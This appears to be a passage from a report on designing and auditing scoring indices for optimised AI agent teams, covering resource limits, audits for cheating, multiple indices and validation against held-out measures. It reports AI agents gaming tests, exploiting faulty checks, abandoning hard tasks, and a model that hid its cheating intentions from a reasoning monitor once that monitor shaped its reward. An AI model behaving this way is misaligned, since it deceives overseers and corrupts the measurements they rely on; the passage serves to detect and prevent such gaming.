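Hard limits can replace the terms in an index that penalise resource use. If every organisation may use up to a million tokens and the index counts only quality, an organisation gets no credit for doing nothing. But optimised teams will tend to use their whole allowance. A designer who wants to reward lower resource use can instead set a minimum quality and compare resource use only among the organisations that reach it.

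The designer can test any formula by scoring an imaginary team that does nothing, which takes a few minutes and no computation. The designer can also score a team that gives the same answer to every question, or one that stops after the easiest tasks. If any of these teams outscores a real organisation, the formula needs changing. These checks cover only the exploits that someone has thought of, so passing them does not make an index safe.

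Audits can find other exploits. In Vaid's experiments, a program flagged suspicious code, and language models reviewed all the flagged submissions and a random 10% of the rest, with the experimental condition withheld. At first, 78% of the flags were correct, but after a revision more than 99% were. The random sample can reveal kinds of cheating that the program misses. If an auditor reads 100 randomly chosen runs and finds no cheating, the true rate is probably below 3%, since a higher rate would produce at least one case 95% of the time. This assumes that the auditor recognises cheating when it occurs, which is harder and more expensive with long transcripts from large teams.

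Adding the audit result to the index can weaken the audit. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intentions there. Evaluators should therefore use audits to disqualify runs or repair tests, and keep the auditor's verdicts out of the score given to a search program.

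Publishing several indices can reveal problems that do not show up in the optimised one. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compared success on a single attempt with success in at least one of 64 attempts. When the researchers applied an optimised harness for classifying text to new kinds of data, single-attempt success rose slightly on two datasets, but success within 64 attempts fell below its original level on every dataset, so the agent could solve fewer tasks overall. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, separate ethics scores showed harm that was not visible in the business scores. However, several indices may rank the organisations differently, and developers may still optimise only the one that attracts attention.

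### While the index still tracks the goal

Developers can still reasonably optimise an index, since there would be little point in measuring it if they never changed an organisation in response to its score. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which searches for better harnesses, raised average test scores by 10.89 points across six benchmarks, and Lin and colleagues' teams also improved on unseen tasks. For some uses, performance on new tasks does not matter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents revise their harnesses while playing unfamiliar video games, where the goal was to do well in the game being played. With Claude Opus 4.8, these agents scored an average of 77.5 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for an agent that had the same number of moves but kept its harness fixed.

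To find out when an index stops tracking its goal, a developer needs a second measure that is closer to the goal and is not used in the search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares a proxy score with a separate "gold" score in this way. For a team that writes reports, the second measure could be experts' judgement of a sample of reports every few rounds. For a team that writes software, it could be hidden tests or the number of faults that users report later.

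The warning sign is an index that keeps rising while the second measure levels off or falls. The developer needs enough data to distinguish this from chance. Suppose a search raises a team's score by 10 points. The developer then runs the old and new versions on 200 unseen tasks, and their outcomes differ on 20% of the tasks. The standard error of the gain is about √(0.2 / 200), or 3.2 points, so the developer could distinguish a full 10-point gain from no gain at all. With 34 tasks, the standard error would be 7.7 points, which is too large to make that distinction.

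The developer should read the runs that improved most if scores rise while runs become much shorter, if the gain disappears when another judge grades the same outputs, or if several agents start submitting the same unusual solution. If the agents found a better way to do the work, the search can continue. If they exploited a faulty test or stopped attempting difficult tasks, the developer should return to the last version that improved on the second measure and correct the index before searching again.
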